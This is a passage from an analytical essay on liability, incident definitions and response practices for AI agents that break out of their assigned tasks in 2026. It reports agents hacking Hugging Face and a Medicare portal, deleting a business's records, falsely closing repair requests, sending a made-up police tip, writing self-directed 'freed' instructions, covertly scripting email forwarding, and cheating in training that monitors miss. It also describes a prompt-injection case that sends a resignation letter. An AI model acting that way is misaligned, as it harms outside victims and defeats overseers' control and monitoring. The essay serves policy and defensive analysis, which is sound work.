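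One could argue that OpenAI was reckless in the Hugging Face case. Its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the paper introducing ExploitGym had also reported in May that agents sometimes went outside their assigned target. But OpenAI had closed the known routes before it resumed testing, and it says its leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages. Negligence would be easier to show than recklessness, which requires somebody who understood the danger and accepted it. In a large company, the on-call staff may know about an alert and the managers about the next test, while nobody knows enough to be reckless.

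Anthropic's first three disclosed break-ins are a good example of possible negligence. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some of the tests connected. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have checked the connection before starting a hacking test. It would not need to decide what the models believed, although Techdirt argues that they could reasonably have thought the connection was part of a simulation.

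The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence is harder to prove while people are still working out what reasonable AI safety practice is. That difficulty matters less for Anthropic's tests, since checking whether a computer is connected to the internet is not new. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said a court can sometimes infer fault from what happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light, nobody needs to study its software to conclude that something was wrong.

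Strict liability would make the most difference in a case like the Medicare portal. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent looking for information had met blocks but "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". According to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, the agent was researching public spending on healthcare and also got into three other government systems. This was a more ordinary job than a hacking test, so the government might struggle to say which precaution OpenAI should have taken, and under strict liability it would not have to. The government would still have to prove a loss, and the portal held overall statistics, not individual patients' claims. Strict liability for the break-in would also not address the twelve weeks that passed before the government heard of it.

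In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for advanced AI in general. American courts already apply it to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous however careful people are. Strict liability would spare juries from deciding what counts as careful AI research. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved it for risks of physical harm, and Calo doubts they would extend it to AI if they consider AI socially useful. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for every kind of AI harm, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) would vary the standard with the setting. Varying the standard seems more sensible than a single rule, because an agent that looks up healthcare statistics is much less dangerous than a hacking agent without its filters.

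### After the first bite

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School compares AI agents to dogs and wolves, based on how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. A chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a discount was a Pomeranian, because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. An agent that empties someone's crypto wallet and has no clear owner is a wolf, and its victim has nobody to sue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pit bulls, because they were dangerous but had an owner.

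Under the traditional rule, which many American states have since changed, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite if he knew, or had reason to know, that his dog was dangerous. A first bite usually gives him reason to know. An AI developer's first incident can likewise change what the developer should foresee. Anthropic's break-ins began in April, so a court should not judge them by what the industry learned in July. But after OpenAI explained the attack on Hugging Face, any developer had reason to check its own tests. A developer that left a hacking test connected to the internet in August would find it much harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

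The developer might reply that its newest model has never caused harm, even if an earlier one did. That is a weak defence if it trained both models in much the same way, or if its own tests revealed the risk. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model had trouble keeping to the scope of a task. If OpenAI had released it anyway and the model had later broken into a system, the company could hardly have claimed to be surprised.

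English courts might take a similar view. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) discusses *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from that case, someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land can be liable for its escape even without carelessness. English courts now also require the type of harm to have been foreseeable, so an earlier escape could affect the outcome.

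When blame depends on what people actually knew, they can benefit from not looking. An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed the break-in by July, it could not help prove that the company was reckless then. Negligence partly corrects this, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have found.

### Whether liability discourages testing and disclosure

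Developers can object that many of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests meant to reveal dangers. If a company has to pay when a test goes wrong, it may run fewer tests and leave its customers to discover the dangers. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". Unclear hacking law could also deter outside researchers who probe AI systems for flaws in good faith, as Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar discuss in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*

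A negligence standard meets the objection about testing fairly well, since a company that isolates its tests properly faces little risk of liability. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision before reducing any safeguards. This record can help the company defend itself against a charge of recklessness. Writing it may also make someone think about the risks beforehand, unless the company treats it only as a legal defence.

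The objection about disclosure is stronger. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by reviewing its own records after OpenAI's announcement, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had kept quiet, they might never have known whom to sue. Suppose that a victim has a one in three chance of finding out without the developer's help, and that its claim would cost the developer $1 million. Confessing costs $1 million, but silence costs only about $333,000 on average. A penalty of $2 million for concealment would make the two equal:

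1/3 × ($1 million + $2 million) = $1 million

A larger penalty for failing to report an incident would make confession more attractive, but it requires a legal duty to report, and California's law did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face.

A no-fault fund is another possibility. A participant in the online discussion *We should push for no fault liability* explains that such schemes, like New Zealand's for accidents, usually pay victims from a central fund. If the fund paid, developers would have less reason to hide incidents, but also less reason to prevent them unless those with more incidents had to contribute more.

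### The debate over an exemption

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability and that Congress should refuse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He argued that holding creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. A week later, he said OpenAI's management, not a collection of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face incident, according to JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026).

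Bessent may have overstated what the laboratories wanted. A few days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. Such a waiver would presumably protect rivals from competition law if they discussed slowing down together, and it would not stop Hugging Face from suing anyone. Bessent's charge fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

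At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill that would explicitly make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, a position at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). AP compares the coming dispute to the one over Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects technology companies from liability for what their users post. The comparison is weak for the break-ins during tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents.

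The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that investigators should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, and should not punish those who lawfully create models that criminals later alter. OpenAI fits neither description, because it had no criminal purpose and no criminal had altered its agents. Patel's approach is compatible with Bessent's, since a company can owe compensation without committing a crime. But if prosecutors don't bring charges and Congress grants an exemption, victims may have no remedy.

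Bessent's argument also leaves out a limit of liability. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of an even larger bill gives it no further reason to be careful. Lawmakers could require insurance, whose availability Abraham and Sharkey also consider. The insurer would then have to price the risk from few past cases, and each new model could make those cases a worse guide.

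## Attempts to treat loss of control as both accident and attack

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published a definition of a break-in by an AI agent, which they call a control incident. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects government networks; and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Their definition requires neither a human attacker nor any damage. Insurers need a definition like this before they can price such break-ins. The agencies also recommend ten voluntary practices that draw on both safety and security.

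### Steps towards a joint approach

People had proposed handling accidents and attacks together before the 2026 break-ins. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, include a 2021 scheme that uses the term "AI incident" for both unintentional failures, such as user error and discrimination, and intentional ones, such as tampering with a model's training data. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that people who manage AI risks should consider both safety and security, and proposed common definitions because the two fields used the same words differently.

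Officials and companies have since adopted parts of this approach, though not necessarily because of that paper. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted at length in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), called on public bodies and companies to add AI to their existing incident response plans. According to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 treats misaligned behaviour as a security risk, alongside accounts that gradually collect too many permissions.

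OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face has one chapter on security lessons and another on alignment lessons. The security chapter calls for controls that work independently of each other. The alignment chapter covers reward hacking and the risks of making models persistent. Developers need both sets of lessons, but putting them in separate chapters makes it easy to overlook how a remedy in one area could cause problems in the other.

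A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The board would have no regulatory powers, but its investigators could start work on a break-in without first deciding whether it was an accident or an attack.

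### What counts as a control incident

The agencies' full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve that word for systems far more capable than people, but the agencies use it to mean AI, so the definition applies without anyone having to show that an agent is cleverer than people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs the agencies to replace "AI" with the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents. The Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434.

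The definition, which appears in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, has five parts:

- One or more agents act. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could therefore count as a single incident.
- The actions are "significant". One unnecessary email to a plumber would presumably not qualify, but larger cases are a matter of judgement.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take them.
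- The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure, which may be explicit or implicit. The housing association would not need a written rule against marking cold boilers as repaired.
- The operator imposed that limit to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight.

The definition does not mention death, injury or financial loss, so it covers much more than California's reporting law does. It also does not depend on the agent's knowledge or intent. An agent can cause a control incident by ignoring a limit it understood or by failing to notice the limit, so responders can avoid the dispute over whether machines have intentions.

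The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The first notes left by agents in OpenAI's shared store in May would probably have qualified as a near miss. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet against the company's rules, which looks like a control incident even though no outsider is known to have been harmed.

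The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The July break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, which needed to expel an intruder, and a control incident for OpenAI, which needed to find out why its agents had broken in.

This contrast is close to the one Qi and colleagues drew between security and safety. But a control incident need not involve a break-in. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outsiders or makes a payment nobody approved.

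### Testing the word "uninstructed"

The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition easily, because OpenAI describes what its agents did as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

One of Anthropic's cases is harder to classify. According to the Hindustan Times, Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. This was one of the tests that Anthropic had wrongly described to its models as offline. One could say that the model was following an instruction to attack and Anthropic had put it in the wrong environment, or that nobody had told it to attack this business. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, so an operator's mistake does not seem to rule out a control incident.

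The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, even though the instructions come from an attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an example that OpenAI built. A user asks an agent to write an out-of-office message, but the agent reads an email with hidden instructions to send the user's boss a resignation letter, and sends it. The user never asked for this, but under the agencies' definition it is not a control incident.

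The exclusion makes sense because the right response depends on the cause. If an outsider's email caused the resignation, the most urgent job is to find the email and warn other people who may have received it. If the agent resigned on its own initiative, the developer has to examine the model. The boundary is less clear when an agent goes beyond the attacker's instructions. For example, hidden text might tell an agent to forward an invoice, and the agent might find the invoice locked and steal a password, which the attacker may not have thought of.

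Agents can also instruct each other. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. If that agent counted as an "adversarial source", the agents that followed its orders would have acted under instruction, and most of the attack might fall outside the definition. It makes more sense to treat the agents as a single group, which nobody outside it had instructed, and the words "one or more" in the definition allow this.

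A model can write what looks like a prompt injection to itself. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had put unrelated instructions into the summaries it wrote to continue a task once its working memory was full. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* quotes a summary in which the model told itself it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". OpenAI found 27 such summaries and described the behaviour as extremely rare. No operator or attacker had written the instructions, so any action the model took because of them would be uninstructed. But an investigator who saw only the summary could easily blame an outsider.

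### When nobody knows the cause

Responders often arrive before anyone knows why an agent acted. When Hugging Face expelled its intruders in July, it did not know whose agents they were, so it could not have known whether anyone had instructed them.

In a sponsored article summarised by Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an expert at BeyondTrust, an identity security company, argues that the agencies' distinction is hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unknown at the time. Investigators have an account, its permissions and a record of what it did, so he thinks they should first ask whose login the agent used and consider the reason for the attack later. In his view, a hijacked or misled agent looks in these records like any other hijacked account, except that it acts faster.

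His company has an interest in making logins the main issue, but he is right about the first hour. The agencies can reply that responders do not need to classify the event by then, because they would isolate the affected systems, cancel the logins and preserve the evidence whatever the cause. They could call it a suspected control incident and correct the label later.

This reply covers most of the early work, but not the decision about other copies of the agent. The agencies recommend pausing similar agents. If an attacker's email caused the trouble, copies that have not read the email may be safe to leave running, but if training caused it, every copy is suspect. Pausing thousands of agents is expensive, and a company has to decide whether to do it before it knows which explanation is right.

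The cause may also stay uncertain. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Rerunning the agent many times at least helps distinguish a common tendency from a rare one, but a developer can do this only if someone kept the model, the instructions and everything the agent had read.

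### Where the ten practices come from

The agencies arrange the practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Most of the practices come from cybersecurity, but several have a counterpart in aviation or the chemical industry:

| Practice | Main origin | Examples |
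|---|---|---|
| 1. Build technical controls | Security | Least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), single-use machines |
| 2. Prepare the organisation | Both | Drills, outside auditors, a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
| 3. Watch for unexpected activity | Security | "Canaries", which reveal that an agent has left its permitted area |
| 4. Test and protect the monitors | Security | Having people and AI systems try to defeat them |
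| 5. Keep and analyse evidence | Security | Logs that resist tampering, copies of the model |
| 6. Stop the activity | Security | Shutting agents down, cancelling logins |
| 7. Check containment before restarting | Safety, with a new element | An after-action report, recovery that does not teach the model bad habits |
| 8. Work with affected parties | Security | Telling victims, sharing timelines with them |
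| 9. Tell the government | Both | Compulsory cybersecurity reports, voluntary reports of near misses |
| 10. Tell the public | Safety | Publishing what others can learn |

Under the second practice, senior leaders should let a run start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This resembles a safety regulator's permission to operate, except that the company gives itself permission. It at least makes somebody senior responsible for a decision like the one in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue.

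Safety engineers would also recognise the advice to check, before a restart, that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. A developer could do this by replaying what the agent did, but a replay alone is a weaker test for an agent than for a boiler, because an agent can look for another route. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July, and a replay might well have confirmed this, but the next agents looked for different ones. The agencies partly allow for this by telling developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

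A few of the recommendations have changed because AI models are both the subject of the investigation and a tool for conducting it. The agencies advise developers to have people verify important facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family. The outside investigators at OpenAI had relied heavily on one of the models they were investigating. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. They advise using AI systems to test controls only where a system that exceeded its task could not harm anything critical, since the test could end in a break-in.

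According to the Russian article, the guidance offers no fundamentally new methods of protection and combines existing ones in a checklist. This is true except for "training-safe recovery", which applies when an incident happens while a model is still learning. The developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes future bad behaviour harder to detect.

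Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 100 training tasks and a monitor catches eight of them. The simplest response is to fix the software and continue training, but all 10 may still earn a reward, and the model will then learn to cheat more. If the developer penalises the eight that were caught, the other two still earn a reward, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Leaving the eight out of training has a milder form of the same problem. Whether the developer penalises the eight or leaves them out, the number of alerts could fall to zero, which would look like success even if the model were still cheating.

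A better recovery would remove the incentive to cheat, for example by removing tasks that have no honest solution. The developer could also return to a copy of the model from before the habit formed, and keep one monitor entirely separate from training so that the model can't learn what the monitor detects. None of this guarantees success. Safety engineering and security offer little guidance here, because fixing a boiler or a lock doesn't risk teaching the next fault or burglar to evade detection.

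### The organisations on the receiving end

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the agencies for writing mainly for AI laboratories. It counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says the true number is probably over 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims it lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

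His strongest point is that evidence may be lost before anyone knows to save it. Organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach of the Medicare portal after 84 days, when an organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save its records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time such records would have been gone for about a month. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

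The victim's logs matter because the agent does not write them. The list of what laboratories should monitor covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. The Mitiga co-founder says it omits the logins and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. He recommends that every organisation give each agent its own short-lived login, keep its own records out of agents' reach, and check any account an agent gives of itself. He also considers the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot.

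The agencies have given some attention to victims. The eighth practice is for laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach others, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. A victim can also use ordinary cybersecurity guidance, because for the victim the event is an intrusion like any other. The same is true of a company whose agent follows a prompt injection. NIST based the practices on this guidance and did not intend them to replace it.

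However, the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on a prompt warning. In the National Law Review article, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct anyway. If courts used them that way, negligence would be easier to prove against a laboratory that ignored them. That would help a victim get compensation, but the warning would still have come too late.

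### NIST's plan for two-part guidance

NIST intends to cover more of these cases by updating SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to computer security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that Part A of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also planned a separate document on capable agents that exceed their task during training and testing, a description that matches the October practices.

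Prompt injection would presumably belong in Part A, and the housing association's false repair records in Part B. Part B would also include deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, because nobody has broken into the chatbot. A system can do harm while technically secure, so the two parts do not simply separate attacks from accidents.

An event like the one in July could involve all three documents. Hugging Face would need Part A, and OpenAI would need the October practices and perhaps Part B. Two companies using different guides may collect different evidence or use different words for the same thing. Participants in the May workshop asked for consistent terms and common report formats, which would reduce this problem. They also wanted contracts to say who must hand over evidence, because the model's developer, the cloud provider and the company using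 the agent may each hold part of it.

NIST has set no deadlines for any of this and is less firmly committed to Part B than to Part A. If only Part A appears, there will be the least guidance for cases in which an AI system causes harm in ordinary use, without an attacker.

### Publishing what happened or keeping it quiet

Safety engineers want to publish the causes of an accident so that others can avoid it, while security teams withhold details that an attacker could use. OpenAI had to choose between these approaches after its agents wrote thousands of messages on a German wiki. The company said there was no clear industry standard for reporting behaviour that was not a conventional security breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

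In September, OpenAI introduced its own rules for reporting misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and each step of the investigation has a deadline. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company wants to publish early, even before it fully understands a case, so that outsiders can test its explanations. But its security and legal duties take precedence when a case affects somebody else. It may also delay publication if, for instance, a model has found an unknown flaw in widely used software.

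Delay is reasonable in that example because the maker of the software needs time to repair the flaw before criminals learn of it. There is less reason to delay reporting a flaw in a model's training, such as a reward that encourages cheating, because criminals can do less with the news and other developers may be using the same reward. It is harder to decide whether to publish a description of how a monitor works, because other developers could learn from it, but so could an agent that read it on the internet or in its training data.

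Full records of an agent's instructions, outputs and actions may also contain people's private information, and lawyers may prefer to limit what a company writes down. The National Law Review article recommends running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the company can keep them confidential in court. This may be prudent for the company, but its competitors cannot learn from a confidential report. A company could reduce this conflict by publishing a short factual account and keeping the legal advice separate.

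### Stopping an agent or watching it

An AI developer could have reason to stop a misbehaving agent at once or to watch it first. Stopping it at once protects outsiders, just as the operator of a chemical plant shuts down a reactor as soon as the pressure becomes dangerous. But investigators may then not learn which other agents were involved or what it left behind for those agents. A detective may follow a burglar for a week for a similar reason, to find out who buys the stolen goods.

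The agencies mostly agree with the plant operator. They recommend that affected agents be shut down automatically and that developers have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or something interferes with it. Shutdown is the right priority when an agent can reach other people's systems. The agents at Hugging Face spread within hours, and the company had not agreed to a study of their behaviour.

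Developers can sometimes treat a loss of control as both an accident and an attack by stopping the agent and studying a saved copy of the model and its surroundings. They could also cut the agent's outside connections and let it continue in a closed environment. However, the agent might notice the change and behave differently, and a replay may not reproduce the original actions.

Stopping too much can also do harm. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that existing incident guides such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for acting people cannot observe. Operators who cannot tell how far a problem has spread may suspend everything. If the housing association had switched off its whole repairs system in January because one agent had falsely closed requests, tenants with genuine requests would have waited longer for heating. Japan AISI therefore assesses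 both how well operators can observe an AI system and how well they can contain it. The two abilities are complementary, since an operator who can see which agent is misbehaving can stop that one and leave the rest running.

### A defence that may have caused the behaviour

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case in which a security measure may have led to misalignment. A few weeks earlier, after its context (the text a model is working from) was reset, an agent had written scripts that would have secretly sent copies of outgoing messages to someone not authorised to see them. The agent did not use the scripts, and no email went out. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI believes the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections" but is uncertain.

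OpenAI has trained models in this way since at least December 2025. It built an automated attacker that invents hidden instructions, tries them on a simulated agent and improves them based on what the agent does. The company then trains its agents against the most effective attacks. This training exposes a model to many examples of what attackers want, which may include secretly forwarding somebody's email. The agent may have reproduced one of these examples after losing track of its real task, but this is only a guess.

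Under the agencies' definition, the case looks like a near miss, since the agent wrote the scripts without instruction but did not use them. A responder who found them on an office computer would probably have suspected an attack, because secretly copying email is a typical aim of prompt injection. The obvious next step would have been to search for an attacker's message. If OpenAI's suspicion is correct, there was no such message to find.

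Training-safe recovery might not prevent this, because it covers what a developer does after an incident, whereas OpenAI was training its models to withstand future attacks. A developer could extend the same caution to every security measure that involves training. It could train two otherwise identical models, one with the defence and one without, and compare how often each writes such scripts after a reset. If the defended model wrote them more often, the developer would still have to decide whether to keep the defence, since without it an attacker's email could more easily make the agent do the same thing.
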